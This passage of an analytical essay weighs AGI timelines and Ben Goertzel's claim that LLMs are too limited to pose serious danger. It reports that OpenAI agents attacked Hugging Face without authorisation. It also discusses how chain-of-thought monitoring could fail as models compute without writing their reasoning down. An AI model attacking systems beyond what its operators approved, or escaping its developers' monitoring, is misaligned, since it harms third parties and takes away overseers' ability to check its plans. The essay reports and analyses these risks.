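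Nearly all these people have something to gain from being right, which is a reason to discount both sides. Brockman and Huang sell LLMs or the chips that run them, while LeCun, Sutskever, Chollet, Voss and Goertzel have founded or work for organisations that pursue other approaches.

Surveys include many more people, but their questions are often vaguer. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 researchers. Taylor Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reports that 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Someone who expected reasoning models to succeed could have answered either way, depending on whether they considered reinforcement learning a current approach. The survey is also older than most of the evidence, and 80,000 Hours' *What the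 hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes how quickly opinions changed afterward. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy thought that making agents work would take another decade. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are only comparable if they define AGI similarly. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute defined it as AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its median expert expected this in 2050, assuming it happens before 2100. Schulman's standard is about as demanding, so the twenty-year gap between their estimates is a real disagreement. But neither forecast settles Goertzel's question, because AGI could arrive in 2030 through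 a new architecture or in 2050 after decades of improving LLMs.

### Limited generality and danger

Goertzel considered it dubious to raise fears of human extinction over LLMs, because they were so far from human-capable AGI. He argued that an AGI that included an LLM would have a very different character, so it would call for different precautions. He held this view of LLMs whether or not Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky are right that advanced AGI is very likely to wipe out humanity unless people design it in a very special way. He disagrees with them and thinks AGI would probably be beneficial if it could reflect on its own reasoning, had goals aimed at broad benefit and received a compassionate education. He publicly opposed the spring 2023 proposal to pause training larger models for six months, which Marcus signed.

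He expected LLMs to spread false information and disrupt jobs, and he traced many of these harms to the models' limitations. A system better at telling truth from falsehood, for example, would spread less misinformation. On this view, progress towards AGI would reduce some of these harms.

His inference was reasonable for the GPT-4 of 2023, which could barely carry out a plan, but it fails as a general rule. An agent that doesn't match people in every respect can still do serious damage if it is very good at one dangerous activity, has access to the right systems and does things its operators never approved. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without authorisation, even though they lacked lasting memory and goals formed over a lifetime. The incident is evidence that a system can be dangerous while falling well short of Goertzel's standard, though not that such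 systems could wipe out humanity.

Researchers may also find a very different design quickly. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argues that if progress with LLMs stalled, companies could turn their money, computers and researchers to finding a replacement. Companies could also use LLMs in the search, which is how Altman hopes to find his new architecture. On 6 September 2026 Pachocki wrote that models would soon be able to improve themselves without human help, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*. He called for "extreme caution" and said he hoped companies would slow down voluntarily until they had agreed on shared safety standards.

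Goertzel was probably right that a different architecture would need different precautions. Developers can currently monitor a reasoning model by reading its chain of thought. Brockman has said that this may work less well as models do more of their computation without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. A system that planned entirely inside a predictive world model might write down nothing, so its developers would need another way to check its plans before letting it act.
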